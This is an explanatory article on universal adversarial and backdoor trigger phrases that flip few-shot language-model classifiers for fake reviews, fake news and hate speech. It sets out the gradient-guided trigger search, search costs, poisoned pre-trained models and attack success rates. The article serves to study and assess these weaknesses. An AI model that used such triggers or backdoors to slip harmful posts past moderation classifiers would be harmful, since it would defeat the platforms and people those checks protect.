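# Few-shot classifiers for fake reviews, fake news and hate speech: robustness to adversarial trigger phrases

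## Few-shot text classifiers, trigger phrases and the three detection tasks

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "spam" or "not spam". Developers now usually start from a pre-trained language model, a neural network that someone else has already trained on large amounts of general text. They then adapt it to their task with labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. A few-shot classifier is built with very few labelled examples, or "shots", usually 16 or 64 for each class.

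Inserting a short sequence of words, called a trigger, into a post can change these classifiers' answers. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Videos Loading Replay". Adding this phrase to the start of a false report that President Obama had resigned changed a fake-news classifier's answer from fake to real, and adding it to the start of an abusive tweet changed a hate-speech classifier's answer from hate to harmless. Xu and colleagues found the phrase by searching the public language model that both classifiers were built on, without needing either classifier.

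### Why moderators train on little data

A moderation team that meets a new scam, slur or rumour has no labelled examples of it at first, and collecting them is slow because much of the work is finding them. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. To collect 64 examples, a team would have to read about 64,000 random tweets at the lower rate and about 2,100 at the higher rate. Searching for known hate words is quicker, but it biases the sample towards abuse that people already know how to spot.

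Annotators also have to agree on the labels, but people confuse offensive, abusive and hateful language. Founta and colleagues needed three trial rounds, with up to 20 judgments on a single tweet, to cut seven candidate labels to four. The whole study took eight months, but wages were a small part of the burden. At the starting rate of five cents for ten tweets, five judgments on each of 80,000 tweets would come to about $2,000.

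Fake reviews are harder still to label, because nobody can look up whether an opinion is true. Liu and Poesio (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection*, treat this as the crucial difference from fake news, where outside sources can help. The review datasets they list are mostly small, and many contain fakes that researchers commissioned from students or crowd workers. Among the exceptions is DeRev, a set of Amazon book reviews that relies on confessions from people who had written reviews for money. Only a company that runs a review site could easily collect real-world fake reviews on a large scale.

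This makes few-shot training attractive, whichever classifiers platforms actually use. Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, fine-tuned a model on 64 examples per class to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It reached 94.0% accuracy on ordinary test sentences, against 95.2% for a model trained on the full training set. Film sentiment is an easy task, though. Xu and colleagues used 16 examples per class for most of their classifiers but up to 64 for fake reviews and fake news, which they found harder.

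### What the labels mean in the three datasets

Xu and colleagues tested their triggers on six datasets. Three are standard tests of classifying film reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic. The other three represent moderation tasks, and in each, the label means something narrower than the task's name suggests.

Salminen, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) generated the fake reviews from Amazon data with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products*. *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier for Detecting Fake Reviews Using Extracted Features* (Anshuman, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the set holds 40,432 reviews, half by people and half by GPT-2. "Fake" here means machine-written, and "real" means written by a person, paid or not.

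That matters because people write many of the fake reviews on sale. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) studied how Amazon sellers buy reviews in large private groups on Facebook and other sites. The dataset's definition would count a review from one of those groups as real. Salminen and Mustak later distinguished the two kinds of fake and studied only the human-written ones. In the original study, Salminen and colleagues report that their detector was also effective on human-written fakes. But Liu and Poesio found the Amazon data in that study very noisy, citing a Spanish entry that was supposed to be a book review but plainly wasn't one.

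People struggle to recognise reviews written by GPT-2, but software detects them easily. Human raters were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the classifier that Salminen and colleagues trained was nearly perfect. Anshuman and colleagues reached 95.4% with little more than counts of words, characters and punctuation. Superlatives such as "amazing" and strings of exclamation marks were among the most useful clues. Their figure is inflated because they removed noisy examples before separating the test reviews, but it still suggests that a classifier can do well on this dataset by recognising patterns typical of one old model. Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, similarly warn that when a dataset combines texts from several sources, differences between those sources can distort a detector's measured performance.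 Anyone generating fake reviews today would also use a much newer model than GPT-2. Mofreh and Steinebach, in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, built a dataset of 78,000 reviews from six large language models, with three writing styles and 117 tones.

The "fake news" articles are satire. *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features* (Yang, Mukherjee and Dragut, 2017) uses some 16,000 articles from 14 websites that declare themselves satirical, including The Onion, and some 169,000 true stories from Google News and large outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. Each article's label depends on its publisher, and nobody fact-checked the articles individually. Yang and colleagues reasonably argue that satire does much the same damage as fake news when readers believe it. But they deliberately left out articles from sites that mix true, fake and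 satirical stories, the ones a moderator would worry about most, because experts would have had to label them one by one.

Each satirical site appears in only one of the training, validation and test portions, so that a model could not succeed by memorising a site's house style. The best model scored 98.4% on the test portion, but a program that always answered "true" would have scored 90%, because 90% of the test stories were true.

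The origin of the hate-speech data is less clear. Xu and colleagues call the task Twitter hate speech detection and cite *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020). Kurita and colleagues used two existing sets of tweets, one from OffensEval, a competition on detecting offensive language, and the other a set of 80,000 tweets from Founta and colleagues, which they call "Twitter". The shared name suggests that Xu and colleagues used the second set, but they do not say so.

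If the tweets come from the Founta set, each label reflects the opinion of about five crowd workers. An eighth of the tweets in that set were selected because they contained an offensive word and scored as strongly negative in an automatic sentiment test; the rest came from a random sample. Xu and colleagues do not explain how they reduced four labels to "hate" and "harmless". Their example of hate is a tweet that insults another user's intelligence and tells them to stop tweeting, which an annotator might just as well have labelled abusive.

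### Two ways to fine-tune

In conventional fine-tuning, developers add a new classification layer to the pre-trained model and train both on labelled examples. Xu and colleagues worked mainly with RoBERTa-large, a public model from Facebook's researchers. It turns a post into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the new layer converts that list into a score for each class. With two classes, even the simplest such layer has 2,048 weights. These start at random values, and in the few-shot setting developers have only 32 or 128 labelled posts to train them on.

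Prompt-based fine-tuning needs no new layer. RoBERTa's original training consisted of guessing words that its developers had hidden from it, and a classification task can take the same form. The false report about Obama shows the steps. The developer first attaches a template, a fixed piece of text with a masked word in it:

> It was ____ . CNN reported that President Barack Obama resigned today ...

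The model then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. A rule called the verbalizer maps predicted words to class labels. Here, it maps the word "fake" to the class *fake* and the word "real" to the class *real*. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that the correct label word becomes more probable on the labelled posts.

A class can have several label words, in which case the classifier adds up their probabilities. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the rule in a general form:

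$$P(y \mid x') = \sum_{v \in V_y} P(\text{masked word} = v \mid x')$$

Here $x'$ is the post together with its template, $y$ is a class, and $V_y$ is the set of label words for that class. Suppose the model gives "fake" a probability of 0.30 and "real" 0.10, and spreads the rest over words that the verbalizer ignores. With one label word per class, each sum has a single term, and the post is classified as fake. If the developer adds "bogus" (0.05) to the fake class and "genuine" (0.04) to the real class, the totals become 0.35 and 0.14, and the label stays the same. The label depends on the model's prediction for one blank, so words that alter this prediction can change the label even if they have nothing to do with the content of the post.

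The developer chooses the wording of the template. Xu and colleagues used "[ ____ review ]" for reviews and "[ ____ speech ]" for tweets. They also tried a null template, which is just the masked word. Each can go before or after the post, which gives four templates per dataset. Most of their published figures are averages over the four.

Large language models can also classify posts without fine-tuning. In zero-shot classification, the prompt contains an instruction and the post but no labelled examples. In-context classification adds a few labelled examples to the prompt.

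### The triggers and the attacker

"Videos Loading Replay" is an adversarial trigger: Xu and colleagues found it by searching an untampered model for an existing weakness. A backdoor trigger is one that an attacker has trained a model to respond to. In the attack Kurita and colleagues studied, the attacker publishes a doctored copy of a pre-trained model and waits for somebody to build a classifier on it. The classifier behaves normally until a chosen keyword appears in a post. Kurita and colleagues assume that the attacker will choose a rare keyword, because a common one would set off the backdoor on unrelated posts and expose it, and fine-tuning would probably overwrite a backdoor tied to a common word. Unlike an adversarial trigger, this kind of backdoor works only if somebody downloads the doctored copy.

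Both kinds can be universal, which means that the same words work on many posts. Much of the older research on fooling classifiers concerns edits made for one input. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mozes and colleagues replaced words in film reviews with rarer synonyms, such as "wonderful" with "tremendous". The accuracy of a RoBERTa classifier fell from 94.9% to 40.8%. The altered reviews still read like reviews, but the attacker has to work out new substitutions for every text. Xu and colleagues note that attacks of this type often query the classifier hundreds of times to produce one successful example. With a universal trigger, the attacker searches once and can then paste the phrase into any number of posts.

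The main threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do, is modest. The attacker has a copy of the public pre-trained model and some ordinary text, and can write a post, but cannot see the classifier or its training data and does not know what task the classifier performs. Most of this is realistic, since anyone can download RoBERTa and spammers control what they write. However, the threat model assumes that the attacker has picked the right pre-trained model, and it leaves out everything a platform might use besides the text, such as the account's history or a human reviewer.

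In one respect, the experiments gave the attacker an advantage that the assumptions rule out. Some of the trigger sets contain one group of phrases for templates that come before the post and another for templates that come after it. Xu and colleagues tried only the group that matched the template's position, and they always placed the phrase between the masked word and the post. An attacker who cannot see the template would have to guess which group to use and which end of the post to add the phrase to, or try both.

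### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test posts that a classifier labels correctly. The prompt-based classifiers of Xu and colleagues averaged 85.9% on fake reviews, 76.8% on fake news and 81.8% on hate speech across the four templates.

Attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled posts whose label changes when the attacker inserts a trigger. If a classifier labels eight out of ten reviews correctly, its clean accuracy is 80%. If adding a trigger to those eight reviews changes four of the labels, the attack success rate is four out of eight, or 50%.

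The attack's success rate depends on how many phrases the attacker may try. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any trigger in a set changes the label, and they typically tried three. Suppose that, out of eight reviews, one phrase flips reviews 1 and 2, another flips 2 and 3, and the last flips only 4. No single phrase flips more than 25% of the reviews, but the rate for the set is 50%. The higher rate applies to a spammer who can post the same review three times, but not to one who has a single attempt.

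The rate also counts genuine reviews that the classifier now calls fake, which doesn't help a spammer. If three of the four changes were genuine reviews now called fake, only one of the four fakes that the classifier had caught would have slipped through. Kurita and colleagues instead report a "label flip rate", which is the share of all toxic or spam posts that the classifier passes as harmless once they contain the trigger. For the ten reviews it would be two out of five, or 40%, because it counts both the fake that slipped through and the one that the classifier had already missed. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* also uses a one-directional measure under the name "attack success rate", the share of posts with a trigger that end up in the class the attacker wanted. A rate of 50% can therefore represent quite different amounts of harm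 in different studies.

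## Attack experiments with triggers found on the public language model

Xu and colleagues built their attack on a search method from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019). That paper introduced universal adversarial triggers, short phrases that make a model give a chosen answer when added to the start or end of any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues imagined an attacker adding a sentence to a fake news article so that a classifier would label it legitimate, but they tested the idea on other tasks, including film reviews.

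### The gradient-guided word search

Wallace and colleagues start from a dummy phrase, "the the the", and improve it one word at a time, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, too many to try them all. Suppose an attacker wants a film-review classifier to call positive reviews negative. The attacker adds the phrase to a batch of positive reviews and measures the loss, a number that is low when the classifier gives "negative" a high probability. The attacker then looks for replacement words that reduce the loss.

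The classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each of those numbers changes, so the attacker can use it to estimate the effect of a swap without running the classifier again. For a trigger word with embedding $e_i$, the best replacement is the vocabulary word whose embedding $e'$ gives the lowest value of

$$(e' - e_i)^{\top} \, \nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L}$$

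Here $\nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss, averaged over the batch. The formula multiplies the change in each number of the word's embedding by the rate at which the loss changes with that number, then adds up the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current word were at (1, 2) and the gradient were (0.5, −1). Replacing the current word with one at (0, 3) changes the numbers by −1 and +1, so the estimated change in the loss is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. For a word at (2, 2), the estimated change is +0.5, so the attacker would choose the word at (0, 3).

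This is a first-order approximation, so it treats the loss as a straight slope around the current word. It works well for small steps, but the nearest other word in the vocabulary may be far away. Wallace and colleagues therefore use the formula only to shortlist, say, 20 words for each position, then try each one in the phrase and keep those that actually lower the loss. Testing more candidates improved the attack greatly. Beam search, which keeps several versions of the phrase at each step instead of one, made little or no difference against classifiers.

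Against a film-review classifier of a type common in 2019, a three-word phrase cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another phrase cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Length helped: on positive reviews, a one-word trigger left accuracy at 46% and a ten-word trigger left it at 13%. Newer models did not fix the problem. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, ran the search on DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model that they had adapted to film reviews. Five tokens cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%. (A token is the unit in which these models process text, either a whole word or a piece of one.)

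Wallace and colleagues were right to bar words that express sentiment from their triggers. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reran the search and found a phrase that cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%, but the phrase was made of insults to the film. Putting "bad bad bad" in front of the reviews was enough to cut accuracy to 37.8%. A review that opens with insults arguably is more negative, so a classifier that changes its answer is not obviously making a mistake. "Videos Loading Replay" is better evidence of a weakness, because the phrase has no bearing on whether a report is true or a tweet is hateful.

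To run the search, a spammer needs access to the trained classifier's inner workings and labelled examples of the task, and rarely has either. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of examples at 900 for film reviews and 9,000 for a task comparing pairs of sentences, but presents a method that needs none. The method starts with a string of "the"s, swaps words until the classifier gives one class a very high probability, and uses the resulting gibberish in place of real reviews. This cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same drop as with real data, though the trigger phrase contained the word "useless", so its meaning may explain part of the drop. The method still needs access to the classifier's inner workings, which a platform can keep secret.

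### Searching with Wikipedia text

Xu and colleagues removed both requirements by searching for triggers on the public model instead of the classifier, and by using ordinary Wikipedia text instead of labelled posts. They reasoned that a phrase that makes the public model guess hidden words wrongly should also make a prompt-based classifier answer wrongly, since the classifier also decides by guessing a hidden word.

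The search text was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Xu and colleagues hid one word in each passage and inserted a trial phrase near the gap. A passage might then begin as follows:

> The ____ was completed Videos Loading Replay in 1889 ...

The public model gives the correct word, perhaps "tower", some probability of filling the gap. The aim of the search is to make that probability as low as possible across many passages. In symbols, it looks for the trigger $t$ that minimises

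$$L(t) = \frac{1}{|D'|} \sum_{(x', y) \in D'} \log P(\text{masked word} = y \mid x', t)$$

where $D'$ is the set of passages, $x'$ is a passage with one word hidden, and $y$ is the correct word. If a phrase lowers the probability of "tower" from 0.8 to 0.1, that passage's contribution to the sum falls from −0.22 to −2.30. To choose the replacement words, Xu and colleagues used the formula and the beam search of Wallace and colleagues, but they started from random words instead of "the the the". Each trigger took 512 passages, in batches of 16.

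Xu and colleagues arranged the passages to resemble a classifier's input. In a prompt-based classifier, the masked word sits at one end of the post, so they masked a word in the first or last tenth of each passage and put the trigger no more than four words away from it, on the side facing the rest of the text. They used only one of these two arrangements in each search for position-sensitive triggers and mixed both when searching for all-purpose triggers. They searched for phrases of three and five tokens, which gave them four trigger sets. "Videos Loading Replay" belongs to the all-purpose set of three-token phrases.

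The search takes little computing time. *LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024), a later study by a separate group, ran its own version of the search with the same number of passages and the same batch size. On a single data-centre graphics processor, finding a three-token trigger took about half an hour and a five-token trigger about an hour. At that rate, an attacker could find three five-token phrases in about three hours.

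Xu and colleagues then tried the phrases on their few-shot RoBERTa-large classifiers, which they had trained on 64 examples per class for reviews and news and 16 for the other tasks. The search for the phrases had not used these classifiers or their training data.

A phrase that works well on Wikipedia text may still fail on a classifier. The search selects phrases that lower the probability of the correct word, but it does not control which words become more likely instead. A classifier compares only the probabilities of its label words. If it gives "fake" a probability of 0.30 and "real" 0.10, and a trigger halves both, it still labels the post "fake", by 0.15 to 0.05. To change the label, the trigger has to reduce the probability of "fake" much more than that of "real", and the search does not favour phrases that do this.

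### Web-page debris as an explanation

Many of the phrases that Xu and colleagues found look like the labels on buttons and menus. Their explanation is that developers copied part of the training text for language models from web pages without removing all the page code and button labels, and that the model learned false associations between these leftovers and the words around them. "Videos Loading Replay", which reads like text from around a video player, would fit this explanation. Such labels often interrupt an article, and the text before them may have little to do with the text after them. A model trained on many such pages could learn to rely less on the nearby sentence when it fills a gap next to a label.

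This explanation is plausible, but it is based on how the phrases look, and some of the position-sensitive triggers don't look like page labels. Xu and colleagues did not count how often such phrases occur in the training text, or check whether a model trained on cleaner text would resist them.

Wallace and colleagues had stronger evidence for their explanation of triggers on the sentence-pair task, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, some words appear far more often in contradictions than chance would predict. They measured this association for every word and found that their triggers ranked near the top. They then took highly ranked words directly from the list instead of searching for triggers. Adding any one of three such words to the second sentence cut a model's accuracy to below 4% on pairs where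 that sentence did follow from the first. Xu and colleagues could run a comparable test by picking common page labels from web text, without any search, and checking whether they fool the classifiers.

Subhash and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They suggest that a trigger works like a summary of the text for which the attacker optimised it. In GPT-2, they found that the internal representation of a nonsensical phrase that makes the model produce racist text lay close to those of racist sentences and further from those of unrelated ones. They present the idea as tentative, and tested it only on text generation. It is also hard to apply to the triggers of Xu and colleagues, who did not optimise for any particular kind of output.

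Xu and colleagues examined the classifiers' internal representation of the masked word, which is a list of 1,024 numbers. In most cases, inserting a trigger changed these numbers substantially. So the triggers disturb the part of the model that produces the answer, but this doesn't explain why these particular words have that effect.

### Results on the three detection tasks

Xu and colleagues report the following attack success rates, in per cent, averaged over the four templates. The last column covers all six datasets.

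| Trigger set | Fake reviews | Fake news | Hate speech | Six-dataset average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, three per phrase | 15.8 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 12.4 |
| All-purpose, three tokens | 35.8 | 36.1 | 35.5 | 29.3 |
| Position-sensitive, three tokens | 34.7 | 45.5 | 45.3 | 36.0 |
| Random words, five per phrase | 17.7 | 12.8 | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| All-purpose, five tokens | 49.4 | 64.5 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
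| Position-sensitive, five tokens | 36.0 | 61.8 | 51.1 | 49.9 |

The main result is the 49.9% in the bottom row. Fake news was the most vulnerable of the three moderation tasks. On all three, five-token phrases worked better than three-token phrases of the same kind, though the gain for the position-sensitive set on reviews was only about one point. Knowing the position of the template helped mainly with short phrases. With five tokens, the all-purpose set did better than the position-sensitive set on reviews and news, and almost as well on average. An attacker who cannot see the template therefore loses little by using all-purpose phrases.

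"Videos Loading Replay" and the two other phrases in its set changed about 36% of the correct answers on each of the three tasks. Xu and colleagues do not give a separate rate for each phrase, but their published examples show "Videos Loading Replay" causing errors in both a fake-news and a hate-speech classifier.

Accuracy under attack is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that stay correct. For fake news and the position-sensitive five-token set, this gives 76.8% × (1 − 0.618) ≈ 29%. The same calculation gives about 55% for fake reviews and 40% for hate speech. The fake news figure is below the 50% that random guessing would score on two equally common labels, but the test is stricter than a single guess because the classifier must be right about the original post and again with each of three phrases added.

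The random phrases are a useful control, because adding any five unrelated words to a post might confuse a classifier. Both kinds of phrase came in sets of three, so the comparison is fair in that respect. On fake news, the searched phrases succeeded nearly five times as often as random ones, which confusion alone is unlikely to explain. The advantage was much smaller on the other two tasks. Searched phrases changed 36.0% of correct answers on reviews, against 17.7% for random phrases, and 51.1% against 29.2% on hate speech. The random-phrase result on hate speech is a serious weakness in itself, and an attacker could exploit it without a search algorithm.

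Xu and colleagues did not test whether the gradient was necessary, because they used their random phrases without picking the best ones. In their film-review experiment, Arockiaraj and colleagues sampled words at random and kept the most damaging ones. This cut accuracy on positive reviews to 11.3%, close to the 8.6% from the gradient-guided search. Their phrases consisted of sentiment words, which are easy to find by chance, so this method may work less well for phrases like "Videos Loading Replay".

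### The effect of the template

The template had a large effect on some tasks. Xu and colleagues compared the hand-written templates with the null template, which is the masked word alone. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Dataset | Hand-written template | Null template |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 15.2% | 70.1% |
| Fake news | 60.9% | 65.4% |
| Hate speech | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| Film reviews, short | 36.1% | 84.3% |
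| Film reviews, long | 37.9% | 55.9% |
| News topics | 7.6% | 60.5% |

These figures seem to combine both five-token trigger sets. The two review figures average 42.7%, halfway between the separate results for the two sets (36.0% and 49.4%), and the other moderation tasks show the same pattern.

For fake reviews, writing "[ ____ review ]" instead of using the masked word by itself seems to remove most of the problem. The remaining 15.2% is slightly below the 17.7% that random five-word phrases achieved. The comparison is rough because the random figure is an average over all four templates, and random phrases may also do less damage with a hand-written template. Still, the searched phrases may have been no more effective than random ones against the better-designed review classifiers.

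One likely reason for the difference is that a hand-written template gives the model clues about the missing word. With the null template, the masked word stands next to the trigger, and no fixed wording suggests an adjective such as "real" or "fake". This can't be the only reason, though. The template that Xu and colleagues used for fake news, "It was ____ .", lowered the success rate by less than five points, while the same words lowered it by 48 points on short film reviews.

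Later results also make the benefit for fake reviews less certain. Xu and Wang attacked classifiers for the same six tasks and found little difference between the two types of template on fake reviews and fake news, but large differences on the other four. They suggest that fake reviews and fake news are harder tasks, on which a simple template doesn't help enough. Another possible reason is that the templates Xu and Wang list all come after the post, whereas Xu and colleagues averaged over both positions. Both studies found that wording helps against triggers for hate speech but does little for fake news.

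The position of the template had no consistent effect on vulnerability. Xu and colleagues found that fake-news classifiers were more vulnerable with the template after the post (68.4% against 57.9%), but hate-speech classifiers were more vulnerable with it before the post (54.9% against 40.5%).

Because templates matter so much, the averages describe few individual classifiers well. The standard deviation across templates is more than 20 points for 17 of the 24 averages that Xu and colleagues report for their searched triggers. The all-purpose five-token phrases averaged 49.4% on reviews with a standard deviation of 39.6 points, so they changed few answers with some templates and most with others. To estimate how often their own review classifier would fail, a developer would have to test it with their own template rather than rely on the average.

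### How much a single phrase achieves

Since a set succeeds if any of its three phrases does, the rate for one phrase is usually lower. If each phrase changes a share $p$ of the labels, and the phrases act independently, the rate for the set is

$$1 - (1 - p)^3$$

Three phrases that each change 20% of the labels would therefore score 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%, almost exactly the headline average. The published rates for the position-sensitive five-token set imply that a typical single phrase would change about 14% of correct answers on reviews, 27% on news and 21% on hate speech.

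But the phrases may not act independently. Some posts are probably easy to flip with any phrase because the classifier was nearly undecided about them. The average rate for a single phrase must lie between a third of the set's rate, if no two phrases changed the same post, and the set's full rate, if all three changed exactly the same posts. For fake news, that range is 21% to 62%. Xu and colleagues published only the rate for the set, not the three separate rates needed to calculate the average.

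Xu and Wang measured the success rate of each phrase separately. Their search also rewards phrases that read more naturally, and they tried several weights for this reward. On each of the six datasets, at least one weight produced a success rate above 70%. A single phrase can therefore be very effective, but these are the best results for each dataset, and an attacker who cannot see the classifier would not know which weight to choose.

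### Which way the labels change

In both published examples with "Videos Loading Replay", the classifier's prediction changes in the direction an attacker would want, from fake to real and from hate to harmless. But the success rates count changes in either direction, and Xu and colleagues do not break them down by class. Their search has no target label, whereas Wallace and colleagues chose in advance which wrong answer they wanted and searched for a phrase that produced it.

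Suppose a classifier has correctly labelled 50 fake reviews and 50 real ones. A phrase that makes it label every review real would change 50 labels and let every fake review through. A phrase that makes it label every review fake would also change 50 labels but would be useless to a spammer. Each phrase has an attack success rate of 50%, and a set containing both would have a rate of 100%.

For fake reviews, the attack must have changed some answers from fake to genuine and others from genuine to fake. Half of the reviews in the dataset are fake, so in a balanced test of 100 reviews, at most 50 correct answers can belong to one class. With a clean accuracy of 85.9%, changes in one direction could affect at most 50 of 85.9 correct answers, or 58%, but the attack changed 70.1% of correct answers with the null template. Changes in one direction could explain this only if the null-template classifiers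 had a clean accuracy below about 71%, which is unlikely because accuracy varied by only a few points between templates. We can't do the same calculation for fake news or hate speech because Xu and colleagues do not give the proportions of the two classes in their test data.

The changes may also split unevenly between classes. In the sentence-pair experiments of Wallace and colleagues, single-word triggers cut accuracy to almost zero on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, but by only about 8 to 19 points on contradictions, depending on the model. They suspect that the models recognise the first kind of pair by the words its two sentences share, and a fixed phrase cannot increase that overlap for every pair. A hate-speech classifier could be similarly uneven, to the benefit of either the attacker or the platform.

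The direction in which a phrase moves the classifier's answers also matters for harmful posts that the classifier had missed. If a fake review already passes as real, a phrase that moves answers towards "fake" would get it caught. The attack success rate leaves out such cases, but the label flip rate that Kurita and colleagues use would reflect them. A tester could compare that rate with the share of harmful posts that pass without any phrase.

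## Comparisons of training-set size and fine-tuning method

Raj and Devi (2023), in *Towards Robustness of Few-Shot Text Classifiers*, write that few-shot learning algorithms are "highly vulnerable to adversarial examples". The classifiers fooled by the trigger phrase "Videos Loading Replay" were both few-shot and prompt-based, and either feature could explain their weakness. A platform can fix the problem by labelling more posts if the cause is a shortage of data, or could switch to a conventional classification layer and keep its small training set if the cause is the fine-tuning method.

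### Triggers against larger training sets

Xu and colleagues retrained their prompt-based classifiers with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples per class and attacked each version. More training data weakened the adversarial triggers but had little effect on backdoor triggers. They show the result in a chart and conclude only that extra data can mitigate the attack.

Extra training data could help a classifier resist triggers simply by making it more confident. Suppose a lightly trained classifier gives "fake" three times the probability of "real" for a false report, and a trigger shifts that ratio fivefold towards "real". The ratio becomes three to five, so the label changes. If further training raises the original ratio to nine, the same trigger leaves "fake" ahead by nine to five. The trigger still shifts the ratio by the same factor, so a stronger phrase might change the label.

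If extra data just widens the margin, it should protect against random words as well as searched phrases. Xu and colleagues did not report results for random phrases at each training-set size, so we can't tell whether this is what happens or whether the extra examples remove a specific weakness. Their largest training set had only 256 posts for a two-class task, so a platform with thousands of labelled posts can't estimate its own risk from this experiment.

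### Triggers against a new classification layer

Xu and colleagues also attacked conventionally fine-tuned classifiers, which have no blank to fill and so needed a different search. RoBERTa puts a marker at the start of every text, and the new classification layer reads the 1,024 numbers that the model computes for this marker. Xu and colleagues searched the public model for phrases that moved these numbers as far as possible. In symbols, they looked for the trigger $t$ that maximises

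$$\sum_{x \in D} \lVert F(x, t) - F(x) \rVert_2$$

where $F(x)$ is the list of numbers for passage $x$ and $F(x, t)$ is the list after inserting the trigger. If the list had only two numbers and a trigger moved it from (1, 2) to (4, 6), the distance would be 5.

The table compares the two kinds of classifier, with results in per cent. All phrases are five words or tokens long, and the searched phrases for the prompt-based models are the position-sensitive set.

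| Classifier and measure | Fake reviews | Fake news | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based, clean accuracy | 85.9 | 76.8 | 81.8 |
| Prompt-based, random words | 17.7 | 12.8 | 29.2 |
| Prompt-based, searched phrases | 36.0 | 61.8 | 51.1 |
| Conventional, clean accuracy | 85.5 | 86.2 | 81.5 |
| Conventional, random words | 11.0 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Conventional, searched phrases | 14.6 | 2.9 | 10.0 |

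The searched phrases were barely more effective than random words against the conventional classifiers. With three tokens, they were slightly less effective than random words, averaging 4.0% over the six datasets compared with 4.8%.

Xu and colleagues explain this by how much fine-tuning changes the model. When they plotted the marker's vector, fine-tuning had moved it a long way, while adding a trigger hardly moved it. A phrase chosen for its effect on the public model therefore has little effect on the fine-tuned classifier. A prompt-based classifier, by contrast, still fills a blank, and its light training leaves it close to the public model. For fake news, Xu and colleagues trained a model with 355 million weights on 128 posts, going through them ten times.

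I would expect some of this to be right, but the experiment is a weak test of it.

For prompt-based models, the search looked for phrases that lowered the probability of the right answer, but for conventional models it rewarded any change in the 1,024 numbers that represent a post, and most such changes may have no bearing on whether the post counts as fake. The plots also cast doubt on the explanation that fine-tuning erased the phrases' effect. If the phrases barely moved the numbers even in the public model, where the search had optimised them to do so, there was little effect to erase. Xu and colleagues also tried a second search objective, but say only that they have not yet found better triggers for conventional classifiers.

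A classifier can still be vulnerable when this method finds no trigger. When Subhash and colleagues searched for triggers directly on a finished film-review classifier, ten tokens cut its accuracy to 0.4% on positive reviews and 1.6% on negative ones. A new classification layer may therefore protect against phrases prepared on the public model, but not against an attacker with access to the finished classifier.

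It is also unclear whether the conventional and prompt-based classifiers were trained on the same number of examples. Xu and colleagues define their few-shot setting as 16 or 64 examples per class, but they describe training only for the prompt-based models. On fake news, the conventional classifiers were more accurate by nine points, which is surprising if both kinds had 64 examples per class. With that many examples, Nookala and colleagues found that conventional fine-tuning averaged 66.2% over six other tasks, compared with 81.4% for a prompt-based method. The prompt-based models also did better in Xu and colleagues' own tests on short film reviews, at 85.5% compared with 78.1%. If the conventional fake-news classifiers were trained on more data, that may explain some of their resistance to trigger phrases.

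The conventional models were still more robust when the triggers were random words, a comparison that unequal searches cannot affect. Averaged over all six datasets, five random words changed 17.7% of the prompt-based models' correct answers and 7.0% of the conventional models'. Part of this difference may come from the null templates, which make up half of the prompt-based average.

### The geometric explanation

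Subhash and colleagues suggest that a trigger works like a summary of the text it was optimised for. This may be another reason why triggers survive fine-tuning. If a phrase occupies a particular region of the model's internal space, and light fine-tuning leaves that space mostly intact, the phrase should keep its effect.

Their evidence comes from ten groups of sentences, including triggers, racist text, sentences about climate change and random English. For each sentence, they averaged the 768 numbers GPT-2 produces per token. They then compressed the averages with UMAP and measured the distances between groups. The racist trigger stayed close to racist text across settings from 3 to 250 dimensions. They acknowledge that compression can distort distances.

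One further trigger was meant to produce text against vaccination, and another to produce claims that the Earth is flat. Both lay close to sentences on their subject, including ones that supported vaccination or denied that the Earth is flat. GPT-2 sometimes wrote sentences taking these opposite positions when given the triggers. Closeness seems to reflect the topic more than the position taken on it. This seriously limits its use in explaining attacks on classifiers, where the attacker needs to change the classifier's answer.

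Subhash and colleagues also checked whether their film-review classifier paid disproportionate attention to the trigger tokens, but found no conclusive evidence that it did.

### Word substitutions favour prompt-based models

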